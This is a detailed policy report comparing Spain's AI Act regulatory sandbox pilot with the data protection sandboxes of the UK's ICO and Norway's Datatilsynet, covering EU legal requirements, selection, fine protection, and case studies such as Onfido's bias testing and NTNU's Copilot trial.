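# Spain's AI regulatory sandbox compared with those of Norway, the United Kingdom and other EU states

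## What an AI regulatory sandbox is and what EU law requires

An AI regulatory sandbox is a time-limited programme in which a public authority guides and supervises selected organisations as they develop or test an AI system. The organisations find out how the law applies to a product before they sell it, and the authority learns about technology that it will later have to oversee. Spain ran the first sandbox built around the AI Act, the 2024 EU regulation that sets common rules for AI, and closed the sandbox in June 2026. The United Kingdom and Norway had started theirs earlier, under data protection law. By August 2027 every EU member state must have its own sandbox or take part in a shared one.

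Financial regulators borrowed the term "sandbox" from computer science, where it means a closed-off environment for running software without risk to other systems. Genicot (2024), in *From Blueprint to Reality*, credits the UK's Financial Conduct Authority with the first regulatory sandbox and dates it to 2015, when the authority published its plan. Marcelin, in *AI regulatory sandboxes*, a briefing for the European Parliament, puts the start in 2016. Start-ups used the British scheme to test payment services, blockchain products and automated claims handling. Regulators in energy, health and transport copied the idea, as did several data protection authorities. The European Commission included it in its proposal for the AI Act in April 2021.

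The evidence behind this spread is modest. *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*, in The Regulatory Review, cites a study in which firms in the UK financial sandbox raised significantly more capital after entry than comparable firms outside it. It also cites critics who think sandboxes make products look officially approved while leaving wider risks unaddressed. Extra capital is a sign of investors' confidence, but it is weak evidence that the products became safer or more lawful.

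Regulatory sandboxes can offer participants very different things. Nearly all offer guidance, meaning that officials explain what existing rules require of a particular product. Some add protection from fines: the rules still apply, but the authority will not punish a participant who breaks one while following its advice. A regulatory exemption goes further and temporarily releases the participant from a legal duty that still binds its competitors. The data protection sandboxes of the UK and Norway grant no exemptions, but sandboxes in other fields may. On 4 December 2026 the member states agreed a recommendation on regulatory sandboxes in general, under which temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements can apply (The Brussels Times, *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*, 2026). *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) describes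 the proposal for this recommendation as non-binding. The recommendation does not change the AI Act's rules.

Four questions separate one sandbox from another:

- What law does it rest on?
- Which AI systems does it admit?
- Which authority runs it?
- Does it offer guidance on the rules, or relief from them?

For sandboxes under the AI Act, most of the answers lie in Articles 57 and 58.

### The duty on member states

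The AI Act regulates AI systems according to their risk. It bans a few practices and imposes strict duties on high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring or medical devices. Most other systems face few or no duties. The duties fall mainly on the provider, the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name.

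The amended text of *Art. 57 AI Act AI regulatory sandboxes* requires each member state to ensure that its competent authorities have at least one national sandbox operating by 2 August 2027. A state can build its own, set one up jointly with other states, or join an existing one that gives it equivalent national coverage. Regions and cities may add more. The state must also give the responsible authorities enough resources for the work.

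The original deadline was 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended it by a year and entered into force on 27 July 2026. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules, which sandboxes are supposed to prepare companies for. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in the regulated products of Annex I, such as medical devices. Lawmakers cited late technical standards and the late appointment of national authorities.

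Under the new calendar, if a state opens its sandbox on the last permitted day, a maker of hiring software there will have only four months before its duties begin. Under *Article 58*, the authority may take three of those months to decide on the maker's application.

Sandboxes are open to any provider that meets the selection criteria, whatever the risk level of its system. Genicot considers high-risk systems the most logical candidates because most of the Act's requirements concern them. The Act allows two kinds of competent authority to run a sandbox: market surveillance authorities, which check systems already on sale, and notifying authorities, which appoint and monitor the bodies that certify systems. Genicot thinks market surveillance authorities are better suited because running a sandbox consists largely of giving advice on compliance.

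Since the Omnibus, the AI Office, the Commission's own AI regulator, may also open a sandbox at EU level, but only for systems that it supervises itself. It supervises systems built on a general-purpose AI model (the kind behind chatbots) if the same company or group made both the system and the model. This category has exceptions for regulated products, critical infrastructure, the courts, and certain systems from police, border authorities and financial institutions. The Office also supervises AI that forms part of a very large online platform or search engine. Small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) and slightly larger "small mid-caps" would get priority, although few companies of that size train general-purpose models or run very large platforms or search engines.

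### From sandbox plan to exit report

A project starts with a sandbox plan, in which the provider and the authority agree on objectives, conditions, timeframe and methods. The provider then develops, trains or tests its system under supervision for a limited time before the system goes on the market. The authority advises on what the AI Act requires and helps identify risks, especially to health, safety and fundamental rights.

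The sandbox plan may include testing in real-world conditions, outside the laboratory and on real people. The authority and the participant must agree on specific safeguards for such tests, and since 2026 the testing plan has formed part of the sandbox plan. Companies can also test high-risk systems in the real world without joining a sandbox. The Omnibus extended this option, previously limited to Annex III uses, to regulated products. *Experimental regulation for AI governance with regulatory sandboxes* (Ruschemeier, 2025) leaves open whether this alternative will draw companies away from sandboxes, which require cooperation with a supervisor throughout.

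If a system processes personal data, the national authority must involve the data protection authority, which supervises that part of the project within its own powers. The same applies to other regulators whose field covers the system. If testing reveals a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, the participant must reduce it. If there is no effective way to do so, the national authority can temporarily or permanently suspend the test or participation in the sandbox, and must inform the AI Office if it does.

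When a sandbox project ends, the authority writes an exit report on its activities, results and lessons. If the provider asks, the authority also issues written proof of what the provider successfully completed. The provider can use both documents in the conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Market surveillance authorities and notified bodies (the independent certifiers) must take them "positively into account" and speed up the procedure to a reasonable extent.

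Completing a sandbox does not give a provider the legal presumption of compliance that comes from following a harmonised standard, an official technical specification for meeting the Act. But the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025), in its October 2026 update, reports that only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has been published, and the rest are still in development. Until they are published, a sandbox exit report may be among the better pieces of evidence a provider can show. The exit report becomes public only if both the provider and the authority agree, but authorities must publish their annual sandbox reports online, at least in abstract.

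### Fine protection and the dispute over it

Article 57(12) of the AI Act protects sandbox participants from administrative fines for infringing the Act, provided they keep to the sandbox plan and the terms of their participation and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. A company that ignores a warning loses this protection. The protection covers only fines, so the authority can still order corrections or stop the test.

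The exemption from fines refers only to "prospective providers", while the preceding sentence, on liability, covers both providers and prospective providers. A company that already sells a system and brings a modified version to the sandbox therefore cannot be sure from the text alone that it is exempt.

The protection from fines covers other laws only where the authority responsible for them took an active part in supervising the system and gave guidance on compliance. For example, if the data protection authority did both, it may not fine the participant under the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law. If it was not involved, the AI authority's approval of the project does not bind it.

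Sandbox participants remain fully liable for harm their experiments cause to third parties. The state can waive a fine because the fine is owed to the state, but compensation is owed to the injured person, who had no agreement with the authority. The Regulatory Review reports criticism that the rule may deter developers from joining. It also notes that in healthcare or employment, individuals bear the harm from a failed test, which seems the stronger consideration.

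Scholars disagree about the practical effect of these rules. Genicot doubts that the protection from fines matters much. The Act's requirements apply once a system is on the market or in service, but sandbox projects take place earlier, when authorities cannot fine a company for neglecting duties it does not yet have. The Omnibus strengthens this argument because the high-risk duties apply to nobody until December 2027. Genicot thinks the real relief comes from real-world testing. The Act does not treat such a test as placing a system on the market, so a company can try a high-risk system on real people without meeting most of the requirements, which Genicot calls "closely akin to a regulatory exemption".

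Ruschemeier worries instead that sandboxes might concede too much. They should not become a "data protection discount" or an easy way to avoid fines, and privileges for selected companies conflict with the principle of equal treatment. On this view, the public expense of a sandbox is justified only if regulators learn from it and fundamental rights remain central.

Article 57 partly addresses both, since it waives a penalty without suspending any duty. Supervisors keep their corrective powers, significant risks must be mitigated, and participants avoid the penalty only if they follow official advice.

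The GDPR applies as soon as a developer feeds personal data into a system, even in a laboratory, so the sandbox's protection from fines removes a penalty that a data protection authority could otherwise impose. The legal basis for that protection is also weakest under data protection law. Genicot questions whether the AI Act can limit the powers that authorities hold under other laws, and recommends that legislators amend those laws to match. The Omnibus did not settle the matter. Article 2(7) of the Act, in its 2026 wording, leaves the GDPR unaffected except for Article 4a, on using sensitive data to correct bias, and Article 59, on reusing personal data in sandboxes for certain public-interest systems. It makes no exception for Article 57, which contains the protection from fines. A data protection authority that wanted to fine a participant could therefore cite Article 2(7), while the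 participant could cite Article 57.

### The Commission's draft rules

Article 57 leaves many practical points open, including who can take part and what they pay. Article 58 requires the Commission to settle these through implementing acts, which are binding rules that prevent the 27 member states from running different versions of the scheme. Participation in one country's sandbox must have the same legal effects in all the others.

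The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/* (2025) is the draft of such an act, published for comment in December 2025. It would admit systems that are not yet on the market, or that are about to undergo substantial modification. Authorities would weigh at least five things in choosing among applicants:

- the applicant's need for help with specific regulatory or practical problems
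- what regulators and the wider sector could learn
- the contribution to the public interest and EU policy
- the maturity and economic viability of the proposal
- how innovative the system is

SMEs would take part free of charge, apart from exceptional costs. Larger companies might pay a fee from a published list, in proportion to the costs. Rejected applicants could appeal. The draft also requires the sandbox plan to include, among other things, an end date, the legal duties under examination and any use of personal data. The authority would have two months after a project ends to deliver the exit report. Neither that report nor the written proof would count as a declaration of conformity, the document in which a provider formally declares that its system meets the legal requirements, and leaving a sandbox would not count as official approval to sell the system.

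On 6 March 2026, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, commented on a draft that the Commission had sent it in February. It objected to the test of economic viability because authorities might find this difficult or even impossible to judge, and because the AI Act contains no such criterion. It also wanted the sandbox plan to set out which categories of personal data a project may process and with what safeguards. Since Article 59 covers only certain public-interest systems, it asked the Commission to state expressly that all other projects still need a valid legal basis under data protection law. Its last main concern was that an AI authority can suspend a project because of risks to fundamental rights, but the rules did not clearly require it to consult the bodies that specialise in those rights. The EDPS asked for a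 duty of mutual assistance.

Marcelin noted in April 2026 that the Commission had not yet adopted the draft or any other implementing act, and in May The Regulatory Review described the Commission as still working out the details. The draft no longer matches the Act. It gives August 2026 as the deadline for national sandboxes, and the Omnibus now requires the implementing acts to cover governance as well, including the role of data protection authorities. It is unconfirmed whether the Commission adopted a final version in the second half of 2026. Without common rules, Marcelin observed, member states have to design their sandboxes and train their staff independently.

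## Spain's pilot, 2022 to 2026

Spain planned its sandbox while the AI Act was still a proposal. *Shifting sands for AI in Europe*, by the think tank Boston Global Forum, says Spain announced it on 27 June 2022 at an event with the European Commission. Companies and officials would work together to practise applying the new rules before they became binding, and the lessons would go into guides for everyone else.

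Almost three years passed before the first participants started. The government published a draft decree in May 2023 and took comments from 19 to 29 May, according to *A new "sandbox" for artificial intelligence* (2023), by the law firm Uría Menéndez. In October, the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation invited companies and specialists to register their interest (*Open the pre-registration process for the participation of entities and experts*, 2023). A caretaker cabinet approved the final text on 7 November, and *Real Decreto 817/2023* (2023) appeared in the BOE, Spain's official gazette, on 9 November. It took effect the next day, and the preamble cites the urgency of starting the pilot as the reason. The first call for applications came thirteen months later.

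### A decree for an unfinished law

A royal decree is a regulation that the government makes without a vote in parliament. This one relied on Article 16 of Spain's 2022 startup law. The article allows time-limited environments for testing new technology in regulated activities, or new ways of supervising it, but only if there is an overriding reason of public interest.

The AI Act was not yet law, so the decree used the Council's negotiating position of 25 November 2022. It copied the Council's list of high-risk areas into an annex and took its technical requirements from the same text. The ministry was to update the participants' documents if the negotiations changed anything important. The delay made this mostly unnecessary, because the AI Act became law in 2024 and the call for applications that December used the Act's own list of high-risk systems.

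The competition authority, the CNMC, thought the plan was unusual for a sandbox. In its *Informe sobre el proyecto de Real Decreto que establece un entorno controlado* (2023), the CNMC pointed out that participants would not be exempt from existing rules and would comply early with requirements that did not yet bind anyone. The pilot was meant to give companies and supervisors a head start, not to help Spain write better rules, since the rules would come from the EU.

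### Who could enter and who ran it

The decree admitted high-risk systems, general-purpose systems and foundation models (large models that developers can adapt to many tasks). A system had to be mature enough to go on sale or into service by the end of the pilot. Products already on the market could also enter, and the preamble referred to those undergoing substantial changes. Each provider could enter only one system and had to be resident in Spain, have a permanent establishment there, or belong to a group with a Spanish lead member. Organisations that only used an AI system could join alongside its provider.

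Military and national security systems were ineligible, as were manipulative systems, social scoring and most real-time facial recognition by police in public places.

The call for applications was narrower than the decree. The Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service (2024), which had taken over the project, asked only for high-risk systems. Each application also had to include between one and five SMEs or startups, according to the slides for the information day, SEDIA's *Convocatoria de acceso al entorno controlado de pruebas* (2025). Out of 100 points, applications could earn 30 for social, business or public impact, 25 for the type of organisations involved and 20 for innovation. Explainability and transparency together were worth only 5, the same as maturity.

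SEDIA, the ministry's State Secretariat for Digitalisation and AI, was the competent authority. It chose and supervised the participants and could remove them, and it had to do this with its existing resources. Independent experts advised the participants without pay. AESIA, Spain's new AI supervisory agency, gained experience in a supporting role, mainly by reviewing documents and simulating conformity assessments.

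### A participant's path through the pilot

SEDIA planned for the pilot to last twelve to thirteen months. Participants began with training on draft guides to the Act's requirements. Each system was then assessed to find where it fell short, and the provider agreed an implementation plan with SEDIA. The plan set out which requirements the provider would work on, a timetable, an estimate of the effort and weekly goals.

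Article 11 of the decree lists the requirements:

- a risk management system
- training, validation and test data that meet quality criteria
- up-to-date technical documentation
- automatic logs of events throughout the system's life
- enough transparency for users to interpret the results, and no discriminatory bias
- electronic instructions for use
- human oversight, through suitable interfaces
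- appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity

Under Article 12, the provider then changed its system to meet the plan. SEDIA could supply technical guides and individual advice. It also held meetings, in principle monthly, where participants compared experiences and which other authorities and the European Commission could attend. Afterwards, the provider had to write a report on how the changes affected the gender gap.

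Under Article 13, the provider assessed whether its system met the agreed requirements, and checked its quality management, technical documentation and plan for monitoring the system after sale. It then filed the paperwork with SEDIA. If the officials were satisfied, they called the provider in to present and justify its self-assessment. If they were not, the provider had three months to correct the failings, and SEDIA could demand specific tests. A provider that still fell short had to leave the pilot.

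In the last stage, post-market monitoring under Article 14, the provider collected data from users or other sources to check that the system still met the requirements while in use. For a product already on sale, the provider could limit the monitoring to one or a few customers. Throughout the pilot, participants had to report serious incidents that might break the law. Those who completed every stage received a certificate and an assessment of their results.

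### What the decree withheld

Access was free, but participants received no payment and bore the cost of adapting their systems. The CNMC cited a Commission estimate of €6,000 to €7,000 for making an average AI system compliant, with wide variation between cases. A participant who left early had no right to compensation.

The pilot did not exempt participants from regulation. Article 16 of the decree required full compliance with the GDPR and Spanish data protection law. A new medical device still needed its ordinary conformity assessment before going on sale, whatever happened in the pilot. Participants were liable for harm to others if they had broken a rule or been at fault.

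The self-assessment had no legal effect outside the pilot. A company could show its certificate to customers or investors, but authorities did not have to take it into account, unlike an exit report under Article 57.

The decree also did not protect participants from fines. This made little difference for the high-risk duties, because they were not due to apply until August 2026 at the earliest, after the pilot had closed.

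The GDPR, by contrast, applied from the first day. The decree left the powers of other authorities unchanged, so the data protection authority could still fine participants. Several participants worked with sensitive material such as faces, bank transactions and health data, so protection from GDPR fines might have been useful to them.

### Twelve systems, eleven finishers

The call opened on 23 December 2024 and closed on 30 January 2025, a week later than first announced. It drew 44 applications. On 3 April 2025 the ministry named twelve provisional winners in *El Gobierno pone en marcha el primer entorno de pruebas* (2025):

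| Area | Provider | System |
|---|---|---|
| Essential services | Dedomena Artificial Intelligence | Credit scoring from a person's bank transactions |
| Essential services | Centro de Investigación en Tecnoloxías da Información e as Comunicacións de Galicia | Processing of transcripts from Galicia's 112 emergency centre |
| Biometrics | Veridas | Age checks at vending machines |
| Biometrics | Herta Security | Video surveillance with facial recognition in crowds |
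| Employment | Adevinta Jobs | Ranking of applicants on the job site InfoJobs |
| Employment | Shakers | Matching of freelancers with company projects |
| Critical infrastructure | Imotion Analytics | Real-time detection of incidents at transport sites |
| Critical infrastructure | Loradix RED | Cybersecurity for the remote management of electricity distribution |
| Machinery | Airbus Operations | Assistant that answers operators' questions about standard instructions, using Google's Gemini |
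| Medical devices | Bit&Brain Technologies | Treatment and prevention of sleep problems, using wearable sensors at home |
| Medical devices | Tucuvi Care | Patient monitoring through automated phone calls |
| In vitro diagnostics | Made of Genes | Estimates of metabolic disease risk from clinical and genetic data |

The ministry expected up to 18 SMEs and 6 startups to take part, including one French organisation. There were more companies than AI systems because applicants had to bring smaller partners. The ministry's closing announcement gives the same figures for the 44 applications, which appears to be a mistake.

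The selected systems cover a wide range of commercial uses. None come from education, policing, the courts or migration, although the call had invited systems from all four areas. In several of these areas the state uses AI on people who cannot refuse, and the pilot gave officials no practice with such cases.

The pilot closed on 12 June 2026. In *Government successfully concludes Europe's first artificial intelligence sandbox* (2026), the Ministry for Digital Transformation and Public Service reported that eleven systems had completed it. The ministry did not identify the twelfth system or explain what had happened to it. María González Veracruz, the Secretary of State in charge, said the project had shown that safe and trusted AI was possible in practice.

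This claim is hard to test. Under the decree's procedure, finishing should mean that officials accepted the provider's self-assessment, not just that the provider took part. But the ministry that ran the pilot also judged its results, and it did not say in its announcement how many systems fell short at first, what the providers had to change or what it cost them.

### The guides, and the report that was due

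The pilot's main product is a set of 16 guides, which AESIA published on 16 December 2025, while the pilot was still running. According to AESIA's *Support guides for compliance with the AI Act published* (2025), two introduce the Act and thirteen cover technical requirements such as risk management, data governance, transparency and cybersecurity. The last is a checklist tool that providers can use to check their own systems against each of the obligations for high-risk systems. Organisations that deploy such systems can use it too.

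The guides are meant for use until the EU's harmonised standards are ready. They are not binding, and following them does not prove compliance. AESIA said it would update the guides once the Omnibus had passed, so a revision is now due.

The decree also required SEDIA to publish a report on the pilot itself on its website, with conclusions, good practices and recommendations. SEDIA repeated this commitment to applicants in January 2025. The closing announcement refers readers to the guides and does not mention a report. It is unconfirmed whether SEDIA has published one since.

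The guides are a poor substitute for an account of the pilot's results. Companies can learn from them how to meet a requirement, but other governments planning sandboxes would also want to know which requirements caused trouble and how much staff time the project took. Norway's data protection authority publishes exit reports on its sandbox projects. Spain's decree kept participants' information confidential. Guides and reports could use it only in anonymised form, or with consent when they used a specific company's practice as an example. Those rules would still have permitted a general account of the results.

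### Criticism of the draft decree

The CNMC supported the pilot but worried about competition, because participants would have more mature products than their rivals when the Act began to apply. It therefore wanted objective selection and places for all or most of those interested. It also wanted the authorities alone to write the guides, and wanted them to publish in good time everything they learned from the pilot.

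The final decree met some of the CNMC's requests. It defined foundation models, which the draft had not done, and removed the preference for public bodies and the ban on systems developed purely for scientific research. The CNMC had also complained that the selection criteria were vague and had no weights. The decree left the criteria broad but required each call to publish weights, which the 2024 call did.

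The CNMC's other objections had no effect. It saw little reason to require a Spanish establishment when the AI Act would apply across the EU, or to limit each provider to one system. It had also warned against favouring companies because of their size, yet the call made smaller companies compulsory partners. The pilot had places for only 12 of the 44 applications.

The consumer federation CECU (2023) objected to the short consultation and to the choice of the Council's text, which it considered weaker on fundamental rights than the version the European Parliament was developing. It asked for a fundamental rights impact assessment of every system in the pilot, a role for civil society, and a ban on testing systems that the final Act might prohibit.

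The final decree met few of CECU's demands. The government added life and health insurance to the list of high-risk uses, which CECU had criticised for leaving insurance out. The decree also lets the expert advisers contribute to the guides, a role CECU had found missing. But it requires only the gender report, not a fundamental rights assessment. CECU had wanted civil society represented on a monitoring commission, but the decree has no such commission. Injured people must still show that a participant broke a rule or was at fault, although CECU had argued that AI systems are too opaque for this to be fair.

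CECU's warning about prohibited systems was partly right. The decree kept software that predicts whether a person will commit a crime on its list of eligible systems, and the final AI Act bans such predictions when they rest solely on profiling or personality traits. None of the twelve systems made such predictions. CECU had also objected to tests of remote facial recognition in public places, including by private companies. The ministry later selected Herta's crowd surveillance system. This was lawful in principle, because the Act treats remote biometric identification as high-risk and prohibits only some uses. But it was the kind of system for which CECU most wanted a rights assessment.

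The government also obtained an opinion from the data protection authority, the AEPD, according to the decree's preamble. The final text requires applicants to declare that they comply with data protection law, and SEDIA could ask for further proof.

### Expiry and the AI bill

The decree was to last for 36 months at most, or until the AI Act became applicable in Spain. The 36 months ran out in November 2026, so SEDIA can no longer use the decree to open another call.

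According to the CNMC's summary, the draft decree would have lapsed when the AI Act entered into force. That happened in August 2024, four months before the first call, so the pilot would have ended before it began. The CNMC had warned that projects might be cut off abruptly and asked for a way to continue them under the new law. The government did not add a transition, but it changed the final decree to lapse when the Act applies, which the minister took to be 2 August 2026. The pilot finished seven weeks before that date.

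The pilot's successor depends on a bill that the cabinet approved on 26 May 2026. The Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of parliament, published it on 12 June as *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026). The bill would set penalties for breaches of the AI Act, name the Spanish authorities responsible for the Act and regulate sandboxes under Article 57.

According to the ministry, only market surveillance or notifying authorities could create new sandboxes, each within the sector it supervises. The authorities responsible for policy in that sector and for the fundamental rights at stake would have to take part. This requirement would partly meet CECU's demand, although it covers public bodies and not civil society.

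The bill would also divide the work among more authorities than the pilot did. It makes the AEPD the market surveillance authority for biometric identification and border control, and the governing council of the judiciary the authority for AI in the courts. Regulators of products such as medical devices would continue to oversee those products, and AESIA would take most of the remaining high-risk uses. A facial recognition company like Herta would therefore apply to the AEPD for a sandbox, and a job site like InfoJobs would apply to AESIA. The ministry's Directorate-General for AI, through which SEDIA ran the pilot, would become a notifying authority, so it could also open sandboxes.

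Congress sent the bill to its economy committee, with amendments due by 30 June. It was still a bill in August 2026, when Congress compiled a dossier on it for members. Whether Congress has voted on it since is unconfirmed. AESIA plans to open new calls under the future law, and Spain has until 2 August 2027 to have a sandbox running again or to join another country's.

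## The data protection sandboxes of the United Kingdom and Norway

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority, admitted its first sandbox participants in 2019. Datatilsynet, its Norwegian counterpart, followed in 2021. *From watchdogs to partners in tech innovation* (Paul and Åm, 2025) reports that a trip to England and talks with the ICO partly inspired Datatilsynet's sandbox. Both authorities are independent regulators that investigate organisations and punish breaches of privacy law. Neither exempts sandbox participants from that law, so either could later fine a company it had helped.

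The ICO's sandbox is open to any innovative use of personal data, with or without AI. Datatilsynet initially limited its sandbox to AI projects, then in 2022 opened it to digital projects in general.

### The ICO's sandbox

The ICO opened applications for a pilot in March 2019. Its *Regulatory Sandbox beta review* (2021) reports 65 applications for a pilot that eventually had ten participants. Applicants had to show an innovative use of personal data, a clear public benefit and a real "grey area" in the law. Heathrow Airport wanted to use facial recognition from check-in to boarding, and the Greater London Authority wanted to combine health, social and crime data to prevent violence. The ICO had planned to finish within a year, but the pandemic delayed the work. Nine of the ten participants left between June 2020 and March 2021.

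Many of the participants' difficulties were basic. Some could not tell which partner in a project was legally responsible for the data. Others assumed that encrypted data was anonymous, although anyone with the key can still identify the people in it. The sandbox team reported these misunderstandings to colleagues who were preparing new guidance on anonymisation.

The ICO reports satisfaction levels of 90% among participating organisations, which received free expert help. The review does not compare them with rejected applicants or check whether participants' products stayed lawful after launch.

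Since the pilot, the ICO has admitted organisations one at a time, as its staffing allows. According to the ICO's entry criteria, an applicant first sends an expression of interest and discusses the project in a call. If the ICO then invites a full application, it scores how innovative the product is and how much the public would benefit. The project must also match the ICO's current areas of focus, and the ICO must have the staff and skills to support it. Participation is free and lasts up to 12 months. Each participant needs an exit plan that, if the project has to stop, protects the people whose data it uses.

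The ICO's sandbox also includes a policing project, an area missing from Spain's pilot. The ICO's *Current projects* page lists a West Yorkshire Police tool that would use machine learning to predict serious harm in domestic abuse cases over the following 12 months. The force entered the sandbox in March 2024.

The most recent entrant listed on the ICO's *Latest news* page is Zebbingo, which joined in February 2026 with a project on AI for children. In July 2026 the ICO promised to make the sandbox faster and its conclusions clearer, so it evidently intended to keep the sandbox running. It is unconfirmed whether the sandbox is accepting new applications in December 2026.

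### "Comfort from enforcement"

Participants receive a written assurance that the ICO calls "comfort from enforcement". Under the ICO's *Sandbox terms and conditions*, an accidental breach of data protection law during development or testing does not immediately lead to enforcement. The ICO first talks to the participant to establish the facts. It considers enforcement unlikely to be appropriate if the participant:

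- tried to identify and reduce the risks
- reports any actual or potential breach immediately
- has acted on the ICO's advice
- stops the data processing in question
- deals with the ICO's concerns promptly and satisfactorily

This assurance is weaker than the AI Act's protection from fines. Article 57 rules out a fine when a participant meets the article's conditions, but the ICO only says how it expects to use its discretion, and its advice does not bind it later. The assurance is broader, though, because it covers enforcement in general and not only fines. But to rely on it, a participant must already have stopped the processing, which an enforcement order might have required anyway.

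The terms also require a product to be unreleased or about to expand significantly, and participants can process personal data for it only in pilots, internal development, tests and demonstrations. The ICO can require safeguards, including arrangements to compensate people who suffer losses in a test.

Participants need the ICO's written consent before telling customers or the press that they are in the sandbox. This reduces the risk that a company will present its participation as official approval. The ICO itself publishes each participant's name and an exit report that the participant can comment on in draft.

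### Onfido and bias in face recognition

Onfido, a company that checks people's identities online, was one of the ten pilot participants. Its software compares a selfie with the photo on an identity document when someone opens a bank account remotely. The company thought its face recognition probably worked less well for some groups. If so, those groups would have more trouble opening accounts.

According to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2020), Onfido planned to label images by group, measure how the software performed on each group, and try different training methods. It would then test the improved software on a different set of labelled images and keep monitoring it.

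To find ethnic bias, however, a company needs data on ethnicity, which data protection law treats as especially sensitive. Onfido labelled each image with the country that issued the person's document. The ICO thought these labels would probably reveal racial or ethnic origin, so Onfido needed an additional legal justification for using them. It cited a provision of the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 that allows the use of such data to monitor equal treatment. The provision applies only if the work does not lead to decisions about particular individuals, is unlikely to cause substantial damage or distress, and leaves out anyone who has objected. In the EU, Article 4a of the AI Act now addresses the same problem.

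The project also raised the question of who was responsible for the training data, which the original plan had not included. Under data protection law, a controller decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor follows a controller's instructions. Onfido was a processor when it checked a customer for a bank, but the ICO considered it likely to be a controller when it combined images from many clients to train its own software. Onfido therefore needed its own legal basis for the training, and people had to be told about it.

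Onfido had difficulty informing people that it might use their selfies to train its software, because clients often built the software into their apps without showing its name. Onfido's contracts required clients to pass on the information. The ICO accepted this as a substantial effort and identified no further steps, although people still had to rely on the privacy notice of a client, such as a bank, to find out.

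The ICO concluded that Onfido had probably complied with the law in this research project and had "reportedly" reduced the bias significantly. The ICO relied on Onfido's account of the results and gave no error rates for the different groups, so its report is weak evidence that the software became fairer. The report is still useful to other AI suppliers with the same legal questions.

### British plans to relax the rules

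The ICO's sandbox cannot support tests that the law forbids. In January 2026 the ICO (2026) reported that it had funding from the government's Regulatory Innovation Office to study a different kind of scheme that would temporarily exempt companies from specific data protection requirements.

The ICO published its findings on 30 July. According to MLex (2026), it found that a sandbox with time-limited exemptions was feasible but would need an Act of Parliament and safeguards for individual rights and the ICO's own independence. UKTN's *ICO explores new data protection sandbox* (2026) reports that the ICO saw public trust as essential and left the decision on legislation to the government.

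The ICO expected significant benefits but little demand. *UK data-law exemptions for AI could bring significant benefits, regulator says* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports an estimate of about 36 participating organisations through 2040, or fewer than three a year. With so little participation, the case for the scheme depends on a few very valuable tests or on lessons that lead to rule changes for everyone.

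The UK government's plans go beyond data protection. In October 2025 the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) proposed an AI Growth Lab, a sandbox for AI products in any sector that current regulation holds back. DSIT's *AI Growth Lab* (2025) called for evidence until 7 January 2026 on a scheme of "targeted regulatory modifications". In a House of Lords debate reported in Westminster Brief's *AI Growth Lab*, a member asked whether safety obligations would be excluded from these modifications, and the minister promised "robust safeguards to protect fundamental rights and safety".

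The legal powers are supposed to come from a Regulating for Growth Bill, which the government announced in the King's Speech of May 2026. The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), published in July, says ministers could temporarily change or suspend legislation so that approved businesses could test products on the live market. This would be a full regulatory exemption, because it could remove the duty itself. If a test went well, the government could legislate to make the change permanent. The AI Growth Lab would use these powers to bring several regulators together to work on one product.

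None of this was in operation by September 2026, when HM Treasury's *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026) said the powers would be ready to use in 2027. It is unconfirmed whether the government has since introduced the Bill in Parliament.

### Norway's sandbox

Norway's 2020 national AI strategy included plans for a sandbox, which Datatilsynet had lobbied for. The first round drew 25 applications and the second 21, with four places in each round. By the end of 2024 Datatilsynet had run 16 projects, most lasting three to six months. Its sandbox budget rose from 3 million kroner in 2020 to 9.2 million in 2022, when the funding became permanent.

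A project typically has a manager who spends about half their time on it, plus two other staff members, such as a lawyer and a technologist. Most of the advice concerns data protection, but other authorities sometimes take part. The equality ombud, for example, helped examine whether a hospital's heart failure algorithm might discriminate between patients.

Applicants must be established in Norway and propose a project that protects privacy and has public value. Datatilsynet also looks for projects that raise questions relevant to other organisations, which one official described as "helping many by helping one". It rejects clearly illegal projects. Paul and Åm point out that an internal committee decides what counts as valuable to society, and that the public cannot fully see how it decides.

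Nine of the 16 projects dealt explicitly with public services, most often health care. Officials told the researchers that they had not intended this. Large public bodies simply had more staff and experience to offer than start-ups did.

#### Copilot at a university

The Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) used the sandbox to find out whether a public body could lawfully use Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Microsoft's office software. The project team mapped 15 typical administrative processes and chose three uses that would also be relevant to other public bodies:

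- gathering information for white papers
- writing meeting notes
- handling cases by email

Fifteen NTNU users then received full access to Copilot. They first had to tidy their files carefully, because Copilot could read every internal document and email they could open.

People who had written to the users had still never agreed to let an AI system read their messages. If a student emailed to ask for special exam arrangements because of an illness, Copilot would have access to that health information. It could also create new sensitive information, for instance by assessing the feelings of people in a meeting.

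Datatilsynet recommended that organisations map the data they hold, assess the privacy consequences and clearly limit the tasks they give Copilot. NTNU decided against full deployment. Other public bodies now have a detailed account of the problems before they buy the same software, although the project would count as a failure if sandboxes were judged by product launches.

#### Projects without a legal basis

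Some projects faced a more fundamental obstacle. NAV, Norway's welfare agency, wanted to predict which people on sick leave would still need follow-up two months later, so it could avoid unnecessary meetings. Datatilsynet concluded that NAV had no sufficient legal basis for processing data on the insured population to develop the tool, and recommended changing the law to provide one.

The Norwegian Police University College proposed PrevBOT, a tool to detect adults grooming children in online chats. Datatilsynet found no legal basis for collecting live chats to build the "linguistic fingerprints" that would train the system. It also found that the law on police databases did not sufficiently cover the use of old criminal cases. One official thought PrevBOT could prevent serious crime but also become "a mass surveillance tool".

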